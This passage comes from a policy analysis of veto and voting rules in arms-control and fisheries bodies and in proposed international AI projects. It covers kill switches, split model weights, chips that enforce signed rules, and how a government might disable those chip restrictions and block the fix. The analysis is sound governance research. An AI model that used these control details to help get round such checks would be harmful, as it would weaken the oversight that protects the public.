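Founders can choose whether an action proceeds or stops by default, depending on their purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a surprise inspection in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An objector therefore needs 31 votes to stop an inspection, but could stop one alone if approval required consensus.

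The UN sanctions on Iran had a similar design. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the sanctions were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025. The Security Council had agreed in 2015 that if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China could not veto the return because it required no vote, while any Western permanent member could veto a resolution to stop it. Russia and China then refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so the default settled the legal question for the Western governments but did not make everyone comply.

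An expiry date can shift power in the opposite direction. If members must renew a control by consensus every year, any one of them can end it by withholding consent. Members who want the control to last should therefore avoid an expiry date, while those worried about a mistaken restriction may prefer one.

### Acting without the body

A veto also loses force if the other members have a good outside option, meaning a way to act without the body's approval. Tsebelis gives the example of French President Mitterrand, who refused to sign decrees that the right-wing majority wanted. The majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, after Russia blocked controls in Wassenaar, governments put them into national law.

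In Maggi and Morelli's model, when a joint action can succeed without everyone, the best rule that needs no enforcement is for supporters to go ahead if there are enough of them and for the rest to stay out. They call this a "coalition of the willing". It works only if the supporters can produce most of the benefit themselves, as the Netherlands and Japan could with lithography machines.

Outside options also affect bargaining inside the body. A member that knows the others will go ahead anyway gains little by holding out, and may accept a compromise to keep some influence. But if the objector can itself leave and build the same technology alone, the majority has less power over it than the voting rule suggests.

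Some measures require the rival's cooperation. If several states want a rival to stop a dangerous activity at home, they need its consent or some means of pressure, whether or not it belongs to their organisation. They lose little by giving it a veto over that measure, since it could already refuse from outside. They lose much more if it can also veto measures they could have carried out themselves.

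Founders could therefore give a rival a veto over limits on its own conduct but not over the other members' joint projects. Maggi and Morelli's finding on high-stakes and technical issues supports a similar division, with unanimity for decisions a government might defy and majority voting for routine work.

### Majority rule with rivals inside

Russia and China belong to both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and neither body gives them a veto. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting for or against. A few questions, including the budget, need a two-thirds majority.

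The OPCW's main decision-making body, a conference of all its members, first tries to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours for further negotiation, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against decides. The 41-member Executive Council also needs a two-thirds majority, but of all its members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

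Russia and China voted against all five decisions in the table.

| Date | Body | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OPCW conference | Let staff identify who used chemical weapons in Syria | 82–24 |
| April 2021 | OPCW conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights as a member | 87–15–34 |
| June 2025 | IAEA Board | Find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations | 19–3–11 |
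| June 2026 | IAEA Board | Tell Iran to declare its enriched uranium and admit inspectors | 21–3–10 |
| September 2026 | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the UN Security Council | 23–3–8 |

Vesti, a Russian state news site, reported the June 2026 count from an unnamed source quoted by the TASS news agency. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the September figures, with Niger as the third vote against. Under a consensus rule, a single opponent could have stopped each decision.

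Russia and China also failed to block a decision in the OPCW, where it needed a two-thirds majority. The case is a particularly clear example of an outside option. In late 2017 Russia vetoed attempts in the Security Council to extend an international investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its opponents then took the task to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. Blocking the decision there in 2018 would have taken 36 of the 106 votes cast, and Russia and China's side had 24.

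Russia did not leave the OPCW after losing these votes. It rejected the new investigators' authority and findings, but it stood for another term on the Executive Council in November 2023 and lost. In the IAEA, Russia and China were defeated in June 2026 and returned for the September vote.

Russia and China still objected to the results, however. On the day of the September vote, they issued a joint statement with Iran that called the draft resolution illegal, according to PressTV's *Russia, China join Iran in dismissing IAEA draft resolution* (2026). PressTV's *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026) reports that a senior Russian diplomat was still calling the resolution "disgraceful" about two weeks later. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and had reason to emphasise their opposition, but the Arms Control Association also reports the joint statement.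 Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted the text without consensus, which suggests that members still value unanimous decisions even where the rules do not require them.

Outvoting Russia and China on the IAEA Board has had a clearer effect on what happens after the vote. The Board can report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China have vetoes there, and the Arms Control Association considers action unlikely. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council responded with binding demands and then a series of sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Majority voting lets the IAEA reach a finding without their support, but new UN sanctions still require neither country to veto them.

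A vote does not by itself change the behaviour of the state it concerns. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites but still refuses access to the bombed ones, despite resolutions by the IAEA's Board. Iranian officials have offered to resume inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

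These cases suggest that Russia and China can tolerate losing votes in an organisation they find useful. But the decisions were about Iran and Syria, and none required Moscow or Beijing to close a laboratory, admit inspectors or give up a weapon. Both governments could stay in and keep criticising the majority with little harm to themselves. A majority decision that restricted their own programmes would give them a much stronger reason to defy it or leave.

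## How has China acted where decisions need its consent?

China has mostly withheld its consent when a decision would have raised a rival's standing or restricted China's own access to resources, and it has let routine technical work pass. The evidence comes mainly from two bodies that decide by consensus, which gives China a veto it lacks in the agencies that inspect nuclear sites and police the ban on chemical weapons. One is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004 and which is the only export control regime it belongs to. The other is the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which sets fishing rules for the Southern Ocean.

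### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Seven supplier states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Since 1992 its members have agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept full-scope safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects all their nuclear facilities. The rule exempts the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, including China. India has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty, so it could not buy reactors or fuel from members.

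In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from this rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the most open critics. China raised doubts late in the talks but did not block the exemption. Goldschmidt (2011) recounts in *NSG Membership* that 46 governments agreed to it, and he thinks the decision damaged the credibility of the whole non-proliferation system. China thus let a rival gain an important privilege when nearly every other member was ready to grant it.

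The exemption allowed India to buy nuclear goods but gave it no say in the group's decisions. India applied for full membership in May 2016, and Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, applied about a week later. China refused to consider India's application in isolation. In a statement quoted by The Quint, China's foreign ministry proposed that members first agree on "a non-discriminatory formula applicable to all non-NPT states" and only then discuss individual countries. The proposal left the criteria themselves open.

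Chinese officials have given much the same reasons ever since. They call the treaty the cornerstone of efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, according to CRSS's *NSG Still a Far Cry For India*. When Nisha Biswal, an official in the outgoing Obama administration, described China as the "one outlier" on India's application, a Chinese spokeswoman replied that membership should not be a "farewell gift" between countries, IBTimes UK reported. In 2019 a spokesman denied that China was keeping India out, saying "No member was blocking any country," according to Scroll.in (2019). That may be formally true, but a member of a consensus body can keep an applicant out indefinitely by insisting that everyone agree on a formula first.

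The case for admission criteria was reasonable. Goldschmidt, a former IAEA official, had proposed 14 conditions in 2011 for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some experts in India, Pakistan and Israel responded positively, according to a follow-up article from the Carnegie Endowment (2011). In 2016 several other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, reportedly including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Turkey, also wanted to settle the criteria before admitting India. India replied that France had taken part in the group without having signed the treaty, NDTV reported.

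China also had a strategic reason to oppose admitting India first, because India, as a member, could have vetoed Pakistan's application indefinitely. A common formula would give both applicants a chance to enter on the same terms. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, tried to address the same problem in December 2016, when he circulated draft commitments for new members. One of them was meant to stop a newly admitted state from blocking another applicant outside the treaty.

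It is hard to say how much difference China's objection made. The countries that had doubts in 2008 gave way under American pressure, and those that had doubts in 2016 might have done the same if China had dropped its objection. Russia has publicly supported India's membership, so China and Russia do not use their vetoes as a bloc. India is still not a member and continues to collect statements of support, including one from Slovakia that India Gazette reported.

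### The reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards either, yet China has continued to build reactors there. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma and agreed to supply a second. The other members accepted both as earlier commitments. Around 2010, China's plans for two more at the same site became public. American officials argued that these went beyond what members had accepted and needed an exemption like India's.

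China replied that the cooperation was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with its international obligations. It reportedly treated the new reactors as part of an agreement with Pakistan that predated its membership. The text of that agreement is not public, so the claim is difficult to check. A narrow exception for signed contracts would be reasonable, but if a general promise of cooperation could cover any later reactor, the safeguards rule would never restrict China's reactor sales to Pakistan. China's later sales make the argument even harder to accept. Two much larger reactors of a newer design started commercial operation near Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

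China made these sales without using a veto. Each member licenses its own exports, so China needed the others' consent only for an exemption, which it never requested. The consensus rule still protected it, because the group could not formally find China in breach without China's agreement. The critics were also in a weak position, because the United States had obtained an exception for its own partner two years before it objected to China's sales, although it had asked the group first.

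China's reactor sales to Pakistan make its stated reasons for opposing India harder to believe. A government that considered the treaty the cornerstone of non-proliferation would have reason to refuse reactors to both countries. China's conduct fits better with a wish to protect Pakistan's position relative to India's, though it may also sincerely believe that the 2008 exemption was a mistake.

### The changes China let pass

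China has regularly consented to technical changes in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Brockmann reports that in 2022 members adjusted the entry on flow-forming machines, which can make rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Brockmann and Héau report that members relaxed some controls on catalysts the following year, alongside the new heavy-water controls. China was also a member in 2011, when the group tightened its rules on exporting the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. That change was more consequential because the same technology can produce material for bombs.

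These decisions show that a regime can still do technical work with China as a member. But China may have sacrificed nothing by consenting, since none of the changes of 2022 and 2023 is known to have cost its industry much. China also remains critical of export control regimes in general. Brockmann and Héau write that it has used a UN committee to accuse the regimes, in thinly veiled terms, of unduly restricting exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and to call for an alternative.

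### Protected areas in the Antarctic

CCAMLR has 27 members, including the European Union. China joined in 2007, and two years later the members set a goal of creating a network of marine protected areas, where they would ban or limit fishing. If they do not agree on a proposed area, the existing fishing rules still apply there, so a veto favours states that want to fish.

| Proposed area | First proposed | Outcome by the end of the 2026 meeting |
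|---|---|---|
| South Orkney Islands | 2009 | Agreed in 2009 |
| Ross Sea | 2012 | Agreed in October 2016 |
| East Antarctica | 2012 | Not agreed |
| Weddell Sea | 2016, with a second phase in 2023 | Not agreed |
| Antarctic Peninsula | 2017 | Not agreed |
| Cosmonauts Sea (proposed by China) | 2026 | Not agreed |

The Ross Sea agreement is the best evidence of what it takes to win China's consent. In October 2012 China, Russia and Ukraine all opposed a proposal by the United States and New Zealand for a marine protected area there. According to *Why China is hesitant about endorsing marine protected area proposals* (Hong, 2023), China doubted that the science justified closing such a large area and disliked the plan to keep it closed until 2064. China changed its position in 2015, after the sponsors added a zone for research fishing of krill. The Wilson Center adds that the agreement followed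 high-level talks between China and John Kerry, then the US secretary of state.

Russia was then the only member still opposed. It blocked the proposal in 2015 but accepted it a year later. *Deal struck for world's biggest marine reserve in Antarctica* (Parry 2016) describes this as the end of a long-held opposition. Dialogue Earth quotes a campaigner who said that Russia agreed in exchange for a time limit. According to The Conversation, the protected area covers 1.55 million square kilometres, with 72 per cent closed to ordinary fishing, but the protection lasts only 35 years. Members will then need another consensus to renew it.

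No later proposal for a marine protected area has succeeded. Mongabay (2025) attributes the 2025 failures to vetoes by Russia and China. Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row without a new protected area.

China's stated objections are about evidence and procedure. At the 2025 meeting, its delegates said that the general rules on protected areas lacked a definition, specific requirements for baseline data and a clear expiry date. They objected to the East Antarctic proposal because they considered its data inadequate and its monitoring plan unworkable. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-Fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) also records that most members thought the existing rules covered most of China's concerns. These members complained that some governments demanded far more evidence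 to protect an area than to let a fishery proceed. The objectors replied that members review fishing rules every year but protected areas only once.

Hong, who is sympathetic to China's position, identifies interests behind these arguments. China has the world's largest distant-water fishing industry and wants to develop polar fishing, although its Antarctic catch was modest when she wrote. It also has little capacity to patrol protected areas, so the United States and countries with territorial claims in the region would enforce the rules, and China might lose influence. On this reading, China mainly wants to protect its future access to the region.

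China has also resisted closer supervision of fishing. In 2015 it blocked measures on vessel monitoring and on observers aboard krill ships, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations Miss Historic Opportunity to Protect Antarctic Waters* (2015). But in 2025 it consented to a register of the carrier vessels that collect catches at sea. New proposals on vessel tracking and krill observers failed that year, but the official report does not identify who objected.

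Russia has obstructed more than China has. In 2022 the United States blamed that year's disagreements squarely on Russia, according to The Independent. According to the 2025 record, Russia was the only member refusing catch limits for toothfish in one area near South Georgia. Most governments concluded that nobody could fish there without a limit, but British vessels continued. China had not joined Russia's veto, but it defended the veto's effect by condemning this fishing as illegal. Other members have also had doubts about protected areas. Hong notes that Norway, like China and Russia, withheld support for the three main proposals in 2018.

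### Sorting the cases by what was at stake

| At stake | Episode | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's status | India's exemption, 2008 | Raised doubts, then consented |
| A rival's status | India's membership, from 2016 | Withheld consent |
| A partner's interests | Reactors for Pakistan after 2004 | Sold them without seeking an exemption |
| China's own access | Ross Sea, 2012–15 | Withheld consent until it won a krill zone |
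| China's own access | East Antarctica, Weddell Sea, Antarctic Peninsula | Withheld consent, usually alongside Russia |
| Routine technical work | Nuclear list changes, 2022 and 2023; register of carrier vessels, 2025 | Consented |

Judging by these cases, China will probably accept technical work that does little harm to its interests, bargain over limits on its own access, and resist decisions that strengthen a rival at a partner's expense. The Ross Sea agreement suggests that such bargaining can succeed, but the agreement took several years to reach, and the protected area it created has an expiry date.

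The 2008 exemption does not fit this pattern, since China consented even though India was already a rival. One explanation is that China avoids being the last government to object. Few others were still objecting at the end of the 2008 talks, more objected in 2016, and Russia usually sides with China on the Antarctic. But Pew reports that China prevented any progress on protected areas in 2014 and mentions no partner, and Biswal thought China was isolated over India. Alternatively, the exemption may have mattered less to China than a permanent seat for India would.

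These few episodes cannot support a precise forecast. They are also less independent than they appear in the table, because India's exemption, India's membership and the Pakistani reactors all belong to one regional rivalry, and the Antarctic proposals raise nearly the same fishing question each year. Sorting the cases also takes judgment. Vessel monitoring, for example, looks like routine technical work but may be politically sensitive because of whose ships would be monitored. The published cases are mostly disputes, so they leave out many decisions that China accepts without comment and can make its record look less cooperative than it is. If sponsors drop proposals they expect China to reject, that has the opposite effect.

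### Has membership changed China?

An alternative reading is that joining these bodies drew China closer to their rules. China was a much less careful nuclear exporter in the 1980s and early 1990s. By the time it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it had signed the NPT and adopted national controls on dual-use nuclear goods. It defended even its sales to Pakistan as allowed under the group's rules, rather than rejecting the rules.

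However, most of that change came before 2004, so membership cannot have caused it. The prospect of membership may have influenced China, or China's interests may already have changed. After joining, China sold Pakistan more and larger reactors.

The Antarctic record offers better support, because in 2026 China moved from objecting to other governments' protected areas to proposing one. *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (Walters 2026) describes documents that set out an area of 127,000 square kilometres in the Cosmonauts Sea, about 8 per cent of the size of the Ross Sea reserve. The proposal would allow krill fishing for part of each year, and the protection would expire after 20 years. José María Figueres, who chairs a campaign for Antarctic protection, cited the proposal as a sign of Chinese leadership in an interview with the state-run Global Times, *Former Costa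 Rican president praises Chinese efforts in marine protection* (Shen 2026).

China has adopted the commission's aim while trying to change what it means. Its proposed amendments to the general rules would require every protected area to have an expiry date and resemble Russia's, according to *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026). Hong predicted in 2023 that China would gradually support the other proposals once members had clarified the balance between conservation and fishing, but three years later China had not done so.

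The 2027 meeting should be a better test. Members plan to return to the Antarctic Peninsula proposal together with new krill rules, after extra talks. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) describes those talks as a chance to break the deadlock. Under China's timetable, members would consider its revised rules at the same meeting, so both sides would have something to trade.

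## What could China block in the AI consortia proposed so far?

By itself, China could block nothing in one proposed AI consortium and nearly every new decision in another. Its power depends on details of each charter, such as which shares carry votes and what happens when an emergency measure expires.

Four papers cover most of the range of proposals. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) outlines a joint project, led by the United States, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would stop anyone from building the most advanced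 AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that block forbidden computations and accept new rules only when enough governments sign them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines an international inspection agency with a separate development project for the United States and its allies.

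| Proposal | China's status | What China can block alone | What happens if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AGI project | Can buy shares, but is not a founder | Nothing | The founders go ahead |
| US–China treaty | One of two members of the governing council | New limits, surprise inspections, sales of chipmaking equipment, amendments, supervised training runs | The old limits stay, and the inspection, sale or run does not take place |
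| Rules built into chips | Probably one of a few states that sign rule changes | Any rule change, if all of them must sign | The old rules continue, the chips shut down, or they allow only basic uses, depending on the settings |
| Agency and allied project | Possibly in the agency, but outside the allied project | Nothing in the allied project; in the agency, it depends on a voting rule that Belfield leaves open | The allied project continues |

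### How Intelsat weighted its votes

MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined later.

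Under a simple majority rule, the United States could have decided everything. The agreement therefore listed 14 kinds of important decision that needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members disagreed after 60 days. If Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

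The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat. American officials avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because they feared the Soviets would stall the talks. The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. The country was well behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international system, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China is a much closer competitor in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

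American control of Intelsat was temporary. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent. The United States had accepted the prospect of a smaller share later in return for a quick deal and control over the early technical choices. MacAskill's draft treaty is also interim, and members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China might be able to negotiate a better position then. However, Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if it expects AI to increase its dominance.

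### The votes in MacAskill's project

MacAskill's project would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he encourages China to join later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

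The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders get 15 per cent between them. MacAskill reserves another 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning roughly those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. He divides half of this equally among the countries and half by population. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

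Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on the values it learns, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amending the treaty and enforcing it are also major decisions.

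Suppose every share carries a vote and China buys the whole 23 per cent. The founders would have 52 + 15 = 67 per cent, just above the 66.7 per cent they need, so China couldn't stop them. China and all the holders of the reserved shares would together have 33 per cent, a third of a percentage point too little to block a decision, so they would still need one founder. Without the reserved shares, China would need founders with more than 10.3 per cent. That is six of the eight smaller founders if they split their 15 per cent equally, although MacAskill does not specify the split.

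Only the United States can block a major decision with its votes alone, because the other members together hold 48 per cent of the votes.

This calculation is more complicated under the draft treaty in the Forethought note, where votes are generally proportional to shares but companies and individuals get none. It is less clear whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. The treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, which suggests that non-members' shares carry no votes. The table shows how the percentages change.

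| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders | China, if it buys the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | 67.0% | 23.0% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| All except the 23%, because companies buy it | 67.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% | – |

China would never have close to the third of the votes needed to block a decision. If the reserved shares carry no votes, it would need founders with more than 7 per cent to vote with it, or four of the eight if their shares are equal. But under the six-founder condition, four founders can already block a major decision without China's votes.

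The type of buyer matters more to the American allies. Once 22 of every 100 shares carry no votes, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself (52 ÷ 78). If the reserved shares don't count, it reaches that point when companies have bought 12 of the 23 per cent on sale. The United States also has two thirds by itself at the start, before any of the shares on sale are bought.

The allies' only protection would then be the condition that six founders agree. MacAskill includes it in his proposal but not in the draft treaty, where two thirds of the votes is enough. Without it, the United States and China, with 75 per cent of the votes between them (52 + 23), could release a model's weights or rewrite the treaty even if all eight other founders objected. With it, they would need five of the allies. China's shares could therefore be more useful for helping the United States pass a decision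 than for blocking one.

The founders would also have physical controls that China would lack, since their leaders would all have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill does not specify whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If it could, New Zealand would be able to shut down the project's computers, while China would not, despite having perhaps twelve times as many shares.

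If a large enough coalition did block a major decision, the effect would depend on the decision. A model without approval would stay undeployed. But enforcement would also need a two-thirds majority, so a coalition that blocked it would protect whoever broke the rules.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts it would join otherwise. He hopes that a near-monopoly on AGI would give the developers time to slow down at dangerous moments, and that a coalition of democracies would be less likely than one country to abuse its power. He calls the details of his proposal "almost certainly off-base".

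The main objection is that China would give up a lot for a vote that cannot stop anything. As a member, it would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations (the calculations used in training, a rough guide to a model's capability). The list of major decisions does not include approving such runs, so the United States could apparently refuse alone. In return, China would get a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. MacAskill accepts that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. But he considers a UN project less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. Members of his project would also cut off all AI-related trade with countries that stay outside and keep training frontier models, which would put pressure on those countries.

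### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

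A technical body under a Director-General would run the monitoring, supervised by an Executive Council. Any country could join the treaty, but the council would start with only the United States and China. Council decisions would need both votes, and either member could veto a decision by the technical body. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend some discussions, but they would have no vote. China could also keep Japan or Britain off the council, because adding either would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment.

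Some measures take effect before the council reviews them, which limits what a veto can do.

| Measure | In effect before review? | What one veto does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research | Yes, for 30 days | The change lapses and the old rule returns |
| Order to pause a worrying training run | Yes | Apparently lifts the pause |
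| Sabotage or military action against a forbidden AI project | Yes | Stops the council from condemning the action afterwards |
| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | No | Prevents the inspection |
| Sale of chipmaking equipment between members | No | Prevents the sale |
| Amendment, budget or choice of Director-General | No | Prevents the decision |

Suppose researchers find a training method that needs only a seventh of the usual computing power. This is plausible, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. The Director-General immediately cuts both training limits to a seventh of their previous level. After 30 days, China refuses to approve the change, and the old limits return.

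The return of the upper limit would do little immediate harm. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the United States could still refuse each one. The return of the lower limit matters more, because developers anywhere could again train models with up to 10²² operations without supervision. With the new method, these would be as capable as models that used to need seven times as many operations. The draft has no rule against reissuing an emergency change after it lapses, but a Director-General who kept doing this would be evading the veto and might lose the council's support for another term.

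Scher and colleagues base their surprise inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless the convention's council stops them. Under their proposed treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if both council members, China and the United States, agree. China could therefore block an inspection of a suspected data centre in China, and the United States could do the same at home. Even after the council approves an inspection, the country concerned has to accept the individual inspectors.

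They rely partly on other ways to catch violations, none of which needs a vote in each case. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared data centres, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. These methods should work well for large sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. A veto on inspections would therefore matter most for small, hidden sites.

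China could also block trade between other members, which no member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can do. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between two treaty members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. China could therefore stop the Dutch company ASML from selling a lithography machine to a factory in South Korea or the United States. The United States could block sales to China in the same way, but the Netherlands and Japan, the main suppliers, would have no vote on any of these sales. Finished chips would be easier to trade, because the technical body would approve sales between members by default.

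Neither China nor the United States could use its veto to stop the other from enforcing the treaty by force. A government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre as a last resort, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. China could not veto an American strike on a Chinese data centre, and the council could not condemn the strike without American consent. Nor could the council find China in breach without China's consent, so enforcement between the two would depend on what each was prepared to do alone.

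A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it believes its supreme interests are at stake. It must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains a possible target if it later tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a determined government might refuse to comply.

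They give China a veto because they think no agreement would work without both leading AI powers. They keep the council small so it can change the rules quickly, and they see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the ban.

The same rule makes the ban hard to tighten, which is the main weakness of the design. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for four years would allow models that would have needed 81 times as much computing when it was set. The treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as training itself. Those restrictions would keep an unchanged limit useful for longer if they work, but if researchers evade them, either member could keep in place a limit that no longer prevents much.

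### Rules built into chips

A veto would be hardest to get around in the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that checks what the chip is doing. This processor might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. New rules would arrive as software updates, which the processor would install only if the required governments had cryptographically signed them.

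Countries can get around Russia's veto in Wassenaar through national law, but that would help less here. The United States could pass stricter laws for companies at home, but it could not tighten the rules on chips in China or relax the rules on its own. It could leave the system only gradually, by making new chips without the extra processor, and the slow exit would give other governments time to react.

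In the basic version, all of a small group of major states or blocs have to sign each update. If China were one of them, it could block any change. Smaller countries could share one signature. The alternative is a vote in which an update needs at least *k* of *n* votes. One state can then block an update alone if its number of votes is at least

*n* − *k* + 1

With ten votes and a threshold of seven, China would need four. If it had three, the other seven would be enough to pass the update. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few.)

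They expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, whatever the formal rule. A state without a veto could be outvoted on rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in its own country. A *k*-of-*n* rule could therefore give China the same power as a unanimity rule would.

What a veto does depends on how the designers deal with expiry. Each update would last for a limited time, perhaps three months, so that users could not keep old rules by refusing to install new ones. If governments fail to agree on a replacement, there are several possibilities:

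- **The chips lock down.** One government could then shut down AI computing everywhere by withholding its signature, and could demand large concessions to restore it.
- **A majority can extend the old rules.** A veto then preserves the existing rules. But if only three governments sign, two of them could refuse an extension and put pressure on the third.
- **Any one government can extend the old rules.** This prevents hostage-taking, but a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.
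- **The chips fall back on a baseline ruleset.** Small computations would always remain possible, and perhaps the use of models already approved as safe, but frontier research would not.

The baseline ruleset makes the *k*-of-*n* rule more acceptable, because an outvoted country could reject an update and still use its chips for ordinary purposes. It also limits the damage a veto could do. If China blocked an update under the unanimity rule, frontier development would stop, but hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models. A country that was behind might welcome that result, since it would stop the leader too. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept losing frontier research indefinitely, and expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

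They also consider a system in which rules can only be loosened. Governments might adopt strict rules after a serious AI accident, then allow more uses as they learned which were safe. A veto would then always favour caution. But governments could not add a restriction when a new danger appeared.

Aarne and Petrie favour unanimous approval mainly because it prevents a group of countries from using the system for political ends. But requiring unanimity also weakens safety, because the rules can only be as strict as the government most willing to take risks will accept.

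A greater danger is that one government might learn to disable the restrictions on its own chips and then veto the update that would repair the flaw or free everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two powers shows why this could destabilise an agreement. It sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 and assumes that losing the race, or a catastrophe, is worth nothing. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

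*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1

Here *U* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating is worth more than cooperation only if *w* is above 0.74. A government that had freed its own chips while its rivals' stayed restricted might put *w* at 90 per cent. Cheating would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2, more than cooperation.

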